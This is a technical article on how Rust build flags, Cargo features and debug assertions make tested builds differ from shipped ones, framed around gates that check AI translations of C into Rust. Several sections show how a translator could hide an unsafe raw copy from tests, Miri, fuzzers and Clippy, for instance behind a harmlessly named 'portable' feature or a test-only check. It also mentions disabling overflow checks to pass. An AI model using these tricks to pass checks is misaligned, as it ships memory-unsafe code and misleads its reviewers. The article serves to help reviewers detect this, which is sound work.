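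An older package file for rust-secp256k1 labels the option "BROKEN CRYPTOGRAPHY". A later version of *Fuzzing*, the instructions for rust-bitcoin, a Bitcoin library that builds on rust-secp256k1, warns "NEVER COMPILE REAL CODE WITH THESE FLAGS", because anybody could break cryptography that a fuzzer can break.

Unlike the fuzzing build of png, this one rejects genuine signatures, and the shipped build rejects signatures made with this one's broken cryptography. Rust-bitcoin's developers warn that the replacement can cause spurious bug reports because it does not preserve mathematical relations between keys that other code may rely on. A developer investigating a crash also has to rebuild with the same flags, because the crash may not occur with the real cryptography.

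`cfg(fuzzing)` interfered with differential testing of rust-bitcoin's hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint. A fuzz test compared these functions with those of RustCrypto, an independent set of libraries. In April 2023, Andrew Poelstra removed the comparison. He explained in his commit message (rust-bitcoin, *Fuzzing*, 2023) that `cfg(fuzzing)` broke the hash functions in a way that would not match any other library. The test could therefore no longer find a real error in them. Less than a week later, he renamed the flag `bitcoin_hashes_fuzz` (rust-bitcoin, *Bitcoin Hashes Library*, 2023). The developers of rust-secp256k1 also stopped using `fuzzing`, after version 0.27.0, because the fuzzer honggfuzz set it automatically and they could not override it. With separate names, a developer can fuzz the real functions or the broken ones.

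Corallo later used the new kind of flag for a smaller change. Cryptographic code often compares values in a fixed time so that an attacker cannot learn from the timing how much of a guess was right. This also hides partial matches from a fuzzer, so he turned off fixed-time comparison in fuzzing builds so that a fuzzer could find a full match step by step (rust-bitcoin, 2025).

### When the C already contains the macro

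A hypothetical C parser reads a packet whose last four bytes are a checksum, and skips the check in fuzzing builds:

```c
int parse_packet(const uint8_t *data, size_t len, struct packet *out)
{
    if (len < 4)
        return -1;
#ifndef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
    if (crc32(data, len - 4) != read_le32(data + len - 4))
        return -1;                      /* damaged packet */
#endif
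    return parse_body(data, len - 4, out);
}
```

A translator can keep the check in every Rust build. This reproduces the C that users run, and leaves the fuzzer to deal with the checksum. It can also carry the split over to Rust:

```rust
pub fn parse_packet(data: &[u8]) -> Result<Packet, ParseError> {
    let (body, tail) = data.split_last_chunk::<4>().ok_or(ParseError)?;
    #[cfg(not(fuzzing))]
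    if crc32(body) != u32::from_le_bytes(*tail) {
        return Err(ParseError);
    }
    parse_body(body)
}
```

This is a faithful translation of both C programs, and a reviewer who finds the flag can trace it to the original. But the Rust flag and the C macro are set separately, one through the Rust compiler and the other through the C compiler, so a test has to set both or neither.

The result can be worse if the translator works on preprocessed C, because the preprocessor removes the unused side of an `#ifndef`, and the compiler options determine which side that is. The instructions for fuzzing Kerberos, a network login system, define the macro in those options, according to a copy distributed by FreeBSD. If someone recorded the options from such a build and gave them to a translator, the Rust would lack the check in every configuration. The source would contain no suspicious flag,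 and differential testing against the C fuzzing build would find no differences. Comparing the Rust with the production C on a packet with a wrong checksum would reveal the fault.

### What differential fuzzing compares

Suppose a gate fuzzes the split Rust version with cargo-fuzz and compares it with a C library compiled in the usual way, so the flag is on for the Rust but the macro is not defined for the C. The fuzzer starts from a valid packet and changes one byte of the body. The C returns −1, while the Rust skips the check and returns a packet if the body is still well formed. The two disagree on nearly every input with a well-formed body, even if the translation is correct. A repair loop given these reports would ask the model to fix a fault that the shipped build does not have.

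Defining the C macro as well removes the false alarms, but then neither program runs its checksum code. Suppose the translator had written `from_be_bytes` instead of `from_le_bytes`, so that the Rust reads the four bytes in the wrong order. For the body `123456789`, the standard CRC-32 checksum is CBF43926 in hexadecimal, and the packet stores it as the bytes 26 39 F4 CB. The faulty Rust reads 2639F4CB and rejects the packet. The shipped program would reject almost every valid packet, although the fuzzer had found no difference between the two programs.

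| Checksum code that runs | Inputs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| C and Rust | Changed by the fuzzer, not repaired | Almost only the rejection of bad checksums |
| C only | Changed by the fuzzer, not repaired | Little, because false disagreements hide real ones |
| Neither | Changed by the fuzzer, not repaired | The parsing of the body, but not the checksum |
| C and Rust | Repaired by the harness | The parsing of the body and the acceptance of correct checksums |

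A translation can have this problem even if `fuzzing` doesn't appear in its own code. If a model replaces calls to a C image library with calls to the png crate, cargo-fuzz turns off the checksum test inside that crate. The C library may still reject an image with a bad checksum.

### Repairing the checksum in the harness

The last row of the table avoids the conflict. The harness, the code that passes each generated input to the programs under test, lets the fuzzer choose the body and then attaches a correct checksum. Both programs keep their checks. For the packet parser, a harness could look like this:

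```rust
fuzz_target!(|data: &[u8]| {
    let Some((&mode, body)) = data.split_first() else { return };
    let mut sum = c_crc32(body);
    if mode % 8 == 0 {
        sum ^= 1;                       // make the checksum wrong
    }
    let mut packet = body.to_vec();
    packet.extend_from_slice(&sum.to_le_bytes());
    assert_eq!(run_rust(&packet), run_c(&packet));
});
```

`c_crc32` calls the checksum code of the original C program, which is the reference for the translation. With the byte-order mistake, the C code accepts the first well-formed packet with a correct checksum and the Rust code rejects it, so the assertion fails almost immediately. The fuzzer no longer needs five days to find a match, because every body comes with its checksum.

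The line that flips a bit is just as necessary, because if every packet had a correct checksum, a translation with no checksum check would pass. Here, 32 of the 256 possible values of the first byte produce a wrong checksum, and the C code always rejects those packets. A translation without the check would accept any of them that had a well-formed body, and the assertion would fail.

This tests the shipped code only if the C is compiled without the macro and neither the translation nor its dependencies change behaviour under `fuzzing`. cargo-fuzz still sets the flag, but it then has no effect on what the parser does.

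Repair takes more work in formats with several checksums. In a PNG file, the harness has to find each chunk before it can recalculate its checksum, and the fuzzer may have damaged the length fields that mark where chunks end. pkg.go.dev's *png-crc-fix* describes a repair tool that its developer needed because image programs rejected fuzzed files at their basic checks. libFuzzer also accepts custom mutators, which are functions that a developer writes to change inputs and which can repair the checksums after each change.

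The harness can also repair signatures if the program lets the tester choose the key, by signing each message with a test key. Signing is slower than copying bytes, and it fails if the program accepts only signatures made with a fixed private key that the tester does not have. The harness also cannot produce data with a chosen cryptographic hash. In these cases, weakening the cryptography may be the only practical way to fuzz the code behind the check, and the real verification function needs its own tests.

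### The flag has several names

No compiler rule makes `fuzzing` the name for a fuzzing build. The png crate declares it in its package file, as it would any custom flag. Operating systems and libraries have made different choices:

| Project or tool | Name | How it is turned on |
|---|---|---|
| cargo-fuzz, afl and honggfuzz | `fuzzing` | Automatically |
| Android | `fuzzing` | Automatically for its Rust fuzz modules |
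| Fuchsia | `fuzz` | By the build configuration |
| rust-secp256k1 | `secp256k1_fuzz` | By the developer |
| rust-bitcoin's hash functions | `hashes_fuzz` | By the developer |

The Android entry comes from Android's *Fuzz modules*. A build file from Fuchsia (2018), another Google operating system, defines separate settings for the Rust flag and the C macro. Fuchsia also documents a harmless use of its flag. When fuzzing a complete program, developers have to exclude the ordinary `main` function with `#[cfg(not(fuzz))]`.

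The name of the fuzzing switch can also vary within one library. In rust-secp256k1, older instructions use `fuzzing`, another version uses `rust_secp_fuzz`, and the package file with the warning about broken cryptography uses a Cargo feature called `fuzztarget`. A gate that scans source code for banned flags would need to check for all three names.

The same code can give different test results depending on which flag the build sets. If a translated library puts its checksum check under `#[cfg(not(fuzzing))]`, cargo-fuzz and Android's build system remove the check, but a Fuchsia build that sets only `fuzz` keeps it. In the Fuchsia build, the fuzzer may spend its whole run on inputs that the library rejects at the checksum, and report no crashes because it has hardly reached the parser.

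## cfg(test) and Cargo features: when the test suite builds another program

Unlike the flag for fuzzing, `test` has only one name, because the compiler sets it. But it is harder to know where the flag applies, because `cargo test` builds several programs and turns the flag on for the library under test in only some of them. Two tests with identical assertions can therefore check different versions of a function. The test command can also change the program through Cargo features, which can have any name.

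### Where the flag is on

Rust programmers keep tests in two places. Unit tests are functions marked `#[test]` in the library's own source, usually in a module under `#[cfg(test)]` so that ordinary builds leave them out. Integration tests are in separate files, in a directory called `tests`. Cargo compiles the two differently, as the Rust developer matklad (2021), in *Delete Cargo Integration Tests*, explains. For a library called `records`, the commands are roughly these:

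```
# unit tests
rustc --test src/lib.rs

# integration tests
rustc --crate-type=rlib src/lib.rs
rustc --test --extern records=librecords.rlib tests/malformed.rs
```

The first command turns on `test` for the whole library and adds a `main` function that runs the tests. For integration tests, Cargo compiles the library normally, with `test` off. It then compiles each test file as a separate program, with `test` on, and links it to the library. Turning on the flag for the test file doesn't affect the library, which has already been compiled.

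Suppose the checked slice in `copy_record` is under `#[cfg(test)]` and the raw copy is under `#[cfg(not(test))]`. A unit test calls the function with the 8-byte buffer whose first byte is 12, checks for the error `TooShort`, and passes. If a programmer moves this test to `tests/malformed.rs`, it will almost certainly fail, because the function now copies 12 bytes and reports success.

In *Cargo Test Expected Macro Use*, a thread on Rust's user forum, someone asks why a function still printed `prod` when an integration test called it. The reply explains that Cargo had linked the test to a library built without `cfg(test)`. According to another forum post, *What are the rules for `#[cfg(test)]`?*, the examples in a library's documentation, which `cargo test` also runs, use the library built that way too. So do the unit tests of a command-line program in the same package, even though the program's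 own code is built with `cfg(test)`.

### Three ways to test a translated library

If a language model translates a C library into Rust and writes unit tests along with the translation, those tests are compiled with `test` on, so they don't check any code under `#[cfg(not(test))]`.

The C project's own tests can call the Rust through a C interface. Rust's *Cargo Targets* lists suitable library types, including `cdylib` for a dynamic library and `staticlib` for a static one. An ordinary `cargo build` compiles the library with `test` off, so the C tests call the raw copy. A C test that checks for −1 on the malformed record would receive 12 and fail. These tests also have the advantage of predating the translation, but they can only call functions that the library exports.

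The third way is to run the translated command-line program and compare its output with the C program's, as the TRACTOR benchmark does. Here too, `test` is off in both the program and its library. Rust programmers can do the same from an integration test, since Cargo builds the package's programs first and gives the test the paths to those programs.

For libraries that other people will use, matklad avoids unit tests and keeps a single integration test program, so that the tests use the same public functions as the library's users. This also means that the tests check code compiled without `test`. They can reach a private function such as `read_record` only through `copy_record`. Developers at Pernosco, a debugging company, go further by switching off the library's unit tests in the package file, making public every function they want to test, and keeping all tests in a separate crate.

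### Mocks and what they leave untested

The best-known reason to compile different code for tests is to substitute a mock, or stand-in, for a component that is slow or hard to control. A test can use a mock file system to simulate a full disk, or a mock network to drop a connection at a chosen moment. If the code under test names a particular type, the substitution has to happen at compile time, according to the documentation for Mockall, a Rust library for creating mocks.

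The `#[double]` attribute from mockall_double, Mockall's companion library, expands `use foo::Foo;` into two imports, one of the real `Foo` under `#[cfg(not(test))]` and one of `MockFoo`, renamed to `Foo`, under `#[cfg(test)]`. Because the attribute generates these lines, a search of the source for `not(test)` will not find them.

The library mock_instant does this for clocks. Its documentation recommends the two imports at the top of the following example. The function below them is hypothetical, and returns the time left before a limit:

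```rust
#[cfg(test)]
use mock_instant::global::Instant;
#[cfg(not(test))]
use std::time::Instant;
use std::time::Duration;

pub fn time_left(start: Instant, limit: Duration) -> Option<Duration> {
    if start.elapsed() >= limit {
        return None;
    }
    Some(limit - start.elapsed())
}
```

A unit test can set a limit of 30 seconds, advance the mock clock by 29 seconds without waiting, and expect an answer of 1 second. It can then advance the clock by another second and expect `None`, and both assertions pass.

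The function still has a bug. It reads the clock twice, and the limit can pass between the two readings. If the first reading is just under 30 seconds and the second just over, the subtraction has a negative result, which a Rust `Duration` cannot represent, so the program panics (stops with an error). The mock clock moves only when the test advances it, so in a single-threaded test both readings are always the same. With a real clock, suppose the readings are 50 nanoseconds apart and the program calls the function every millisecond. The limit then falls between two readings in about

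50 ns ÷ 1 ms = 1 in 20,000

timeouts, which is rare enough to escape casual testing but common enough to stop a busy server.

An integration test would use the real clock, because the library it links to is compiled with `test` off. If the test called `time_left` in a tight loop until a short limit passed, it would trigger the panic in about half of its runs. A programmer could also avoid the split by passing the clock to the function as an argument, so the same function runs with either clock.

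Mocks of files and networks leave a similar gap. In C, a call to `read` can return fewer bytes than the program asked for, so correct code calls it in a loop to get the rest. If a translator drops that loop and the mock file always returns everything at once, the unit tests will still pass. A mock replaces the code that interacts with the real system, where the translation has to preserve many details of the C, such as error codes and partial reads.

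### Features and how Cargo combines them

`test` does not apply to dependencies, so a library needs another switch to offer a mock to its users' tests. For its clock, Tokio has a Cargo feature called `test-util`. According to a copy of Tokio's source published by Apache Teaclave, a secure-computing project, the feature lets a test pause time. If the program then has nothing to do, the clock jumps to the next timer, so a test of a 30-second timeout finishes almost at once. A comment in the source describes an optimization for programs that have `test-util` on in release mode by accident.

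According to Rust's *Features*, a Cargo feature is off unless something requests it. A package can list default features, which Cargo turns on unless the developer passes `--no-default-features`. Passing `--all-features` turns on every feature of the selected packages. Plain `cargo test` uses the defaults, so it tests the wrong features if the program ships with a different set. Testing every set is rarely possible, because *n* independent features give 2ⁿ configurations, or 1,024 for ten features.

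Features also affect which tests run. An integration test can be marked in `Cargo.toml` as requiring a feature, and Cargo skips the whole test file if that feature is off. The test runner never receives those tests, so unlike tests marked `ignore`, they do not appear in its count of ignored tests.

Cargo normally compiles one copy of a dependency for all the packages that use it, with every feature that any of them requests. This is called feature unification. If one package turns off a library's default features and another leaves them on, both get the library with the defaults on. Rust's documentation therefore recommends additive features, meaning that turning one on should not remove functionality.

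A test build can unintentionally differ from a release because of feature unification. Related Rust packages often share a workspace so that they can be built together. According to Rust's *Dependency Resolution*, Cargo combines the features that all the selected packages request from their dependencies. Suppose a gate runs `cargo test --workspace`, while the release script builds only the command-line program. If only another package in the workspace requests a certain feature of a shared library, the tests run with that feature on, but users get a program built without it.

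### A two-crate example

A package can have development dependencies, which Cargo uses only for tests, examples and benchmarks. It can list the same library as both an ordinary dependency and a development dependency, and request different features for each. Which features the library is built with then depends on the resolver, the part of Cargo that selects versions and features.

Rust's own tests of Cargo include a small case. A library called `common` has two features, `f1` and `f2`, and a function that shows which are on. Rewritten and renamed, it is:

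```rust
pub fn features_on() -> u32 {
    let first = u32::from(cfg!(feature = "f1"));    // 1 if on, otherwise 0
    let second = u32::from(cfg!(feature = "f2"));
    first + 2 * second
}
```

The result is 1 if only `f1` is on, 2 if only `f2` is on, and 3 if both are. A second package, called `foo`, requests `f1` for ordinary use and `f2` for tests:

```toml
[dependencies]
common = { version = "1.0", features = ["f1"] }

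[dev-dependencies]
common = { version = "1.0", features = ["f2"] }
```

| Resolver | Result in `cargo run` | Result in `cargo test` |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Version 2 | 1 | 3 |

Version 1 combines all the requests, so a feature meant only for tests also ends up in the program that `cargo run` builds. According to the Cargo documentation, version 2 stops combining features in three situations:

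- It ignores features requested for a platform other than the one Cargo is building for.
- It keeps the features that build scripts and procedural macros need separate from those of the program itself.
- It ignores features requested by development dependencies, unless the command is building something that needs them, such as a test.

The third change keeps test features out of releases, which is what most developers want. It also means a developer who runs `cargo run` and then `cargo test` in the same directory gets two different versions of `common`.

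Version 2 of Cargo's feature resolver became available in Rust 1.51. It is the default for packages that declare the 2021 edition, according to Rust's *Default Cargo feature resolver*. A translated package whose `Cargo.toml` has `edition = "2018"` and no resolver setting therefore still gets version 1. Only the setting of the top-level package or workspace counts. Version 3 selects features the same way as version 2, according to nextest's documentation.

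Even with version 1, users who install a program may not get what its developer tested. *tools (cargo)*, a copy of the proposal behind the new resolver, points out that Cargo has always ignored development dependencies when running `cargo install` or building a package downloaded from a registry. Under version 1, the developer's release build of `foo` would return 3, while a user's installed copy would return 1.

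In Cargo's test case, an integration test also starts the program `foo`, and the program returns 3 even under version 2. Running the finished program is therefore not enough to test the shipped configuration if `cargo test` built it. With version 2, the ways of testing a library compare as follows:

| Test | `test` in the library | Features requested only for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rust unit test in the library | On | On |
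| Rust integration test | Off | On |
| Program started by an integration test | Off | On |
| C test linked to a library from `cargo build` | Off | Off |

The last row holds only for plain `cargo build`. With `--all-targets`, the command also builds the tests and so turns on their features.

### A checked implementation behind a harmless name

Developers often request extra features for tests for ordinary reasons. In the forum thread *Additional features for dev-dependencies*, for example, a tokio developer quotes the package file of tokio-util, which requests tokio's `full` set of features as a development dependency. But the same mechanism can separate the checked build from the shipped one without naming a checker anywhere. Suppose a translator puts `copy_record` in a package with this file:

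```toml
[package]
name = "records"
version = "0.1.0"
edition = "2021"

[features]
portable = []

[dev-dependencies]
records = { path = ".", features = ["portable"] }
```

The package lists itself as a development dependency and requests its own feature. Cargo permits this, and Rust's tests of Cargo confirm that the feature is then on in every test. The only change in the source is to the two predicates:

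```rust
#[cfg(feature = "portable")]
fn read_record(/* ... */) { /* the checked slice */ }

#[cfg(not(feature = "portable"))]
fn read_record(/* ... */) { /* the raw copy */ }
```

Under `cargo test`, the function returns `TooShort` for the malformed record. `cargo miri test` also runs the checked slice and finds no undefined behaviour. `cargo build --release` compiles the raw copy, which reads 4 bytes past the end of the buffer. The release build also uses a different profile from the test build, which matters for debug assertions. This version covers integration tests without naming any checkers, whereas the version with `any(miri, test, fuzzing)` named three and still left integration tests running the raw copy.

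The compiler's usual warnings do not flag the `portable` feature, because the package file declares it. Rust's tests show that Cargo passes the names of a package's declared features to the compiler as expected flags. In one test, the compiler warned about a feature called `f_b` only after the test had removed it from the package file. The `portable` feature also follows the advice to be additive, since turning it on adds a length check without removing anything a caller might need.

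Passing `--no-default-features` doesn't turn the feature off for a test, because `portable` isn't a default feature and the development dependency requests it anyway. A tester has to delete that dependency from the package file, or test the library from outside, for example through its C interface or from a separate package that doesn't request the feature. A fuzz target made with cargo-fuzz is normally a separate package outside the project's workspace, where Cargo ignores the project's development dependencies. The fuzzer would therefore run the raw copy and could well find the illegal read that Miri had missed. If the two checkers disagree like this, it is worth comparing the features in each build with `cargo tree -e features`, which shows which package turned on each one.

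A gate can produce the same mismatch between tested and shipped code without the unusual dependency. Many developers run `cargo test --all-features` to check that all their optional code compiles and works. If the release uses the default features, a translation that puts its length check behind the `portable` feature passes the tests and ships without the check. A gate can prevent this by running every command with the feature set that ships.

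A `portable` feature can also be legitimate. It might replace processor-specific code with plain Rust, and the developer might enable it in tests so the tests run on any machine. A reviewer can check this the same way as a `cfg(miri)` branch, by running both versions on the same inputs.

### Clippy's cfg_not_test lint

The linter Clippy has included a check called `cfg_not_test` since version 1.81. It reports code that an attribute such as `#[cfg(not(test))]` excludes from test builds. According to a comment in Clippy's source code, such code can create the false impression that tests cover an entire program. Suppose a library has 100 lines, 10 of them under `#[cfg(not(test))]`, and its unit tests run the other 90. A coverage tool that counts only compiled lines will report 100% coverage, although the tests ran only 90% of the code that ships. According to the same comment, the check also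 guards against excessive use of mocks.

The lint follows `not` through nested predicates. In Rust's tests for it, Clippy reports `not(any(not(debug_assertions), test))` but ignores `not(not(test))`, which is true only in a test build. The lint would therefore catch the version of `copy_record` whose second function is compiled under `not(any(miri, test, fuzzing))`.

The lint looks only for the name `test`, so it would not catch the version that uses `portable` or the original one, which uses only `miri`. It checks only `cfg` attributes, so it does not report `if cfg!(test)`. Clippy runs with the default features unless told otherwise, so the compiler removes any code that needs another feature, along with its attributes, before the lint can check it. The lint belongs to Clippy's `restriction` group, which is off by default because many projects have good reasons to break its rules. The imports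 that mock_instant recommends, for example, would trigger this lint.

The lint also misses code that exists only in the test build. A translator could keep one version of `read_record`, with the raw copy, and add these lines at the top:

```rust
#[cfg(test)]
if claimed > buf.len() {
    return Err(TooShort);
}
```

The length check would then run in unit tests but not for users. The test build includes all the shipped code, so Clippy has nothing to report, and the coverage figure could correctly be 100%. A lint against every `#[cfg(test)]` would be useless, since nearly all Rust libraries with unit tests contain one. A reviewer can instead look only at uses of `cfg(test)` outside test modules and check whether each one changes what the surrounding function does.

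## debug_assertions: checks that vanish in the release build

By default, Cargo turns the `debug_assertions` flag on for tests and off for releases, so the flag can separate the two without the unusual package file entry that a translator needed for the `portable` feature. Rust programmers use it for checks that would slow a program down in production. The settings that control it usually also determine what happens when the result of an addition doesn't fit its type.

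### Build profiles

Cargo picks a build profile according to the command, unless the developer names one. Rust's documentation lists four built-in profiles:

| Profile | Typical command | Optimization level | Debug assertions | Overflow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dev` | `cargo build` | 0 | On | On |
| `test` | `cargo test` | 0 | On | On |
| `release` | `cargo build --release`, `cargo install` | 3 | Off | Off |
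| `bench` | `cargo bench` | 3 | Off | Off |

The `test` profile inherits its settings from `dev`, and `bench` inherits from `release`. Developers can override any of them. For example, a project with `overflow-checks = true` under `[profile.release]` in its `Cargo.toml` ships with overflow checks. An override can also apply to one package, so a test run can have debug assertions on everywhere except in the translated library. Settings in a Cargo configuration file or an environment variable take priority over `Cargo.toml`, so two machines can build the same source with different checks.

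Cargo reads profile settings only from the `Cargo.toml` at the workspace root and ignores those in dependencies, so a translated library can ship with different settings in different applications. Its developers may test it with overflow checks off, but an application that ships with them on will normally compile the library with them on too.

Tests ignore the profile setting `panic = "abort"`, which makes a panic end the process immediately, because Rust's test runner needs panics to unwind the stack so that the program can catch them. Suppose a translated library catches every panic at its C interface and returns −1. If the release profile contains `panic = "abort"`, the library's Rust tests will still receive −1 after a panic, but the shipped program will abort.

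A build script can also set a flag with any name based on the profile. Cargo passes the kind of profile to the script in the `PROFILE` environment variable. If the script prints `cargo::rustc-cfg=portable` only when the value is `debug`, code under `#[cfg(portable)]` will be compiled into the tests but not into the release build.

### Adding 250 and 10

The following C function adds two unsigned bytes:

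```c
uint8_t add(uint8_t a, uint8_t b) { return a + b; }
```

A translator might write this:

```rust
pub fn add(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 { a + b }
```

If a caller passes 250 and 10, C converts both to `int`, adds them to get 260, and converts the result back to an unsigned byte. This keeps the remainder after division by 256, so the function returns 4. Rust adds the two numbers as bytes, which cannot hold more than 255, so the test build panics because it has overflow checks on. The release build has them off and returns 4, as the C does.

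Integer overflow in Rust is not undefined behaviour. According to Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe*, it is a programmer's error, and the compiler must insert checks for it when debug assertions are on. In other builds, overflow may either panic or wrap. A translation that uses `a + b` and expects the wrapped result, 4, therefore depends on a choice the language leaves open. `a.wrapping_add(b)` returns 4 in every profile. C programmers often wrap unsigned numbers on purpose in hash functions and checksums, so a translator has to recognize these places and use the explicit wrapping methods.

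A gate that tests only the release build would accept `a + b`, and the function would then panic in an application that ships with overflow checks. A gate that uses the test profile would reject `a + b`. A model could respond to the rejection by writing `wrapping_add` or by setting `overflow-checks = false` under `[profile.test]`. Either would make the test pass, but only the first changes the function.

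Wrapping is wrong when the C program compares the sum without first storing it in a byte. Suppose `offset` and `len` are unsigned bytes, and a C function protects a 100-byte buffer with this line:

```c
if (offset + len > buf_len) return -1;
```

A literal translation could be:

```rust
if (offset + len) as usize > buf.len() { return Err(TooShort); }
```

With an offset of 250 and a length of 10, the C code compares 260 with 100 and returns −1. The Rust release build compares 4 with 100 and continues. If the next line uses an unchecked access at the offset, the program reads far outside the buffer. The test build panics at the addition and never reaches that access, so Miri under the default profile reports a panic and no illegal read. Using `wrapping_add` here would make every build wrong. The translator has to convert both numbers to a larger type before adding them, as C does.

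With overflow checks on, the addition behind the `BytesMut::reserve` bug mentioned earlier would also panic instead of wrapping around.

### An index check that only the tests run

`debug_assert!` panics if its condition is false, but only in builds with debug assertions on. A translator could use it to guard an unchecked access:

```rust
pub fn byte_at(buf: &[u8], index: usize) -> u8 {
    debug_assert!(index < buf.len());
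    // SAFETY: the assertion above checks the index.
    unsafe { *buf.get_unchecked(index) }
}
```

The safety comment is true in the test build and false in the default release build. If a test asks for index 11 of an 8-byte buffer, the result depends on the command:

| Command | What happens | If the test expects a panic |
|---|---|---|
| `cargo test` | The assertion panics | Passes |
| `cargo test --release` | The function reads the fourth byte past the end | Probably fails, because nothing panics |
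| `cargo miri test` | The assertion panics before the read | Passes |
| `cargo miri test --release` | Miri reports an out-of-bounds access | Fails with Miri's report |

Someone could reasonably write a test that expects a panic, using Rust's `#[should_panic]` attribute. If the original C reads `buf[index]` without a check, its behaviour on an out-of-bounds index is undefined, so there is no C result to compare with. But the panic improves on the C only when debug assertions are enabled. Users of the release build get the same illegal read as before.

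Whether such a check is acceptable depends on who is responsible for the index. `byte_at` is a safe function, so a caller may pass any index, and the function must prevent undefined behaviour. If it were marked `unsafe` and its documentation required a valid index, the caller would be responsible, and the assertion would only help find callers that passed an invalid one. Linux developers use debug-only checks this way. According to the Linux kernel's *Macro unsafe_precondition_assert*, the macro checks an unsafe function's precondition when the kernel's debug assertions are on, and otherwise does nothing. Its example is an unsafe function whose caller must supply an index within a buffer.

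Rust's *Macro debug_assert* encourages replacing `assert!` with `debug_assert!` only after thorough profiling and, "more importantly, only in safe code". Skipping an assertion in safe code may let the program continue with wrong data, but cannot by itself cause undefined behaviour. Rust's *Macro std::assert*, from an older version of the documentation, says that `assert!` runs in both debug and release builds and that unsafe code relies on it.

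Even without the assertion in `byte_at`, the test build would probably catch the bad index, because the standard library has checks of its own. Before version 1.78, its checks on the preconditions of unsafe functions ran only in debug builds of the standard library itself (Rust, 2024). Many of them now run in user code with debug assertions on, although according to Rust's *Releases*, the details of what they check are generally not stable. Rust distributes the standard library already compiled, but according to its *Macro assert_unsafe_precondition*, the compiler decides whether to include such a check when it generates machine code. For a generic or inlined function, this can happen while it compiles the caller, under the caller's settings.

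These checks can make a test build look safer than its source. `get_unchecked` receives a slice, which includes its length, so the standard library can check the index against that length. The raw copy in `copy_record` receives only a count and two raw pointers, which have no length attached, so the standard library cannot detect that the copy reads 4 bytes too many.

Some published libraries exist mainly to switch between checked and unchecked code. According to Docs.rs' *debug_unsafe 0.1.4*, that library uses debug assertions "as a switch of safe/unsafe behaviour". Another offers a macro for code the programmer believes is unreachable. If the program does reach it, the macro panics with debug assertions on and causes undefined behaviour with them off, according to Docs.rs' *Crate assert_unchecked*. Programmers use such macros so that the compiler can optimize on the assumption that they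 are right. If a test violates that assumption, the test build will expose the mistake. If no test does, the release build has less protection than an ordinary check would have given it.

Changing the predicate in `copy_record` from `miri` to `debug_assertions` would hide the fault from unit and integration tests as well as Miri. Under the default profiles, all of them would run the checked slice and get `TooShort` for the malformed record, without a panic. Clippy's `cfg_not_test` lint would not report the predicate. Running the existing tests with `--release` would expose the raw copy if one of them used the malformed record and compared the result with that of the C code.

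### Side effects inside an assertion

With debug assertions off, the program never evaluates the expression inside `debug_assert!`. This is harmless if the expression only examines data, but not if it changes something. Suppose a record starts with the marker byte 1F (hexadecimal), followed by a version number, and a translator writes:

```rust
debug_assert_eq!(input.next(), Some(0x1F));
let version = input.next();
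```

If a record begins with the bytes 1F 02, the test build consumes the marker and reads version 2. The release build skips the first call to `next`, so it takes the marker as the version and reads 31. Every test with a valid record can pass under the `test` profile while the shipped program misreads every record. The compiler reports no error because it type-checks the expression in both builds. The translator can fix this by calling `next` on a separate line, storing the result in a variable and using only that variable in the assertion.

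Clippy has had a lint for this mistake, `debug_assert_with_mut_call`, since version 1.40. According to its source code, the lint reports calls with mutable arguments inside `debug_assert!`, `debug_assert_eq!` and `debug_assert_ne!`. One example there removes the last element of a vector inside an assertion. The lint is in Clippy's `nursery` group, for lints still under development, so developers have to turn it on.

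It also misses side effects that need no mutable reference. An assertion can delete a file using only its name and check that the deletion succeeded, or increment an atomic counter through a shared reference. Running the tests under both profiles could reveal these cases too, if the tests depend on the file or the counter.

### Translating C's assert

C also lets programmers remove assertions at compile time. `assert(x)` stops the program if `x` is false, but defining the macro `NDEBUG`, usually through a compiler option, removes the assertion along with any side effects in `x`. Rust's `debug_assert!` once worked similarly, and an early version of its documentation tells programmers to turn it off by passing `--cfg ndebug`.

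To choose between `assert!` and `debug_assert!`, a translator needs to know how the C program ships. When the condition is false, the combinations behave as follows:

| Rust | C without `NDEBUG` | C with `NDEBUG` |
|---|---|---|
| `assert!`, any profile | Both stop | Only the Rust stops |
| `debug_assert!`, debug assertions on | Both stop | Only the Rust stops |
| `debug_assert!`, debug assertions off | Only the C stops | Both continue |

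If the C ships without `NDEBUG`, users run its assertions, and `assert!` preserves them. If it ships with `NDEBUG`, `debug_assert!` preserves the behavior of both C builds, because the Rust test build corresponds to the C debug build and the Rust release build to the shipped C. A differential test has to compare corresponding builds. If it compares a Rust release build to C built without `NDEBUG`, it will report a difference whenever an assertion fails, even if the translation is right.

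A C program and its Rust translation can both stop at a failed assertion and still produce different results in a benchmark such as TRACTOR, which compares return codes and error output. A failed C assertion aborts the process, while a panic in a Rust program's main thread normally ends it with return code 101. The error messages also differ.

If C code shipped with `NDEBUG` reads outside a buffer whenever an assertion's condition is false, its behaviour in those cases is undefined, and the translator has nothing to preserve. It can translate the assertion to `debug_assert!` and read the buffer with `buf[index]`, which checks the index in every profile. But if the assertion only checks that a list is sorted, the shipped C may continue and return a well-defined result for an unsorted list. Using `assert!` would stop the Rust program there and change its behaviour.

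Some developers may want that change. Laurence Tratt (2023), in *Rust's Two Kinds of 'Assert' Make for Better Code*, notes that a programmer can spend a day or more tracing a problem back to a wrong assumption, because the effects usually appear much later. An assertion stops the program early and reports where the assumption failed. That is a reason to keep a check in production, but the resulting program is stricter than the C program, and the gate has to allow for the difference.

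Preprocessing can take this choice away from the translator, as it can with the fuzzing macro. If `NDEBUG` is defined, preprocessing removes the assertions before translation. Otherwise, it expands each assertion into a condition and a call to a failure function. The translator may well reproduce this as ordinary code that runs in every profile, even if the C program ships without its assertions.

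### Miri under the release profile

Miri ignores the optimization level when `cargo miri` runs with `--release`. According to a warning in Miri's source code, the option only applies the profile's other settings, such as whether debug assertions and overflow checks are on. The option is still useful because these settings determine whether `byte_at` panics before its illegal read or performs it.

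Miri also turns off MIR optimization by default. In ordinary builds, according to Rust's *mir_opt_level*, the compiler optimizes MIR at level 1 when other optimizations are off and at level 2 when they are on. Miri therefore never interprets exactly the same MIR that the compiler uses to produce the shipped program. This makes Miri's check stricter, because an optimizer may delete an illegal read if the program never uses the result. Miri's developers warn that any optimization may hide undefined behaviour that Miri would otherwise detect.

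For a command-line program whose package uses version 2 of Cargo's feature resolver, the available runs compare with the default release build as follows:

| Command | `miri` | `test` in unit tests | Features requested only for tests | Debug assertions and overflow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cargo miri test` | On | On | On | On |
| `cargo miri test --release` | On | On | On | Off |
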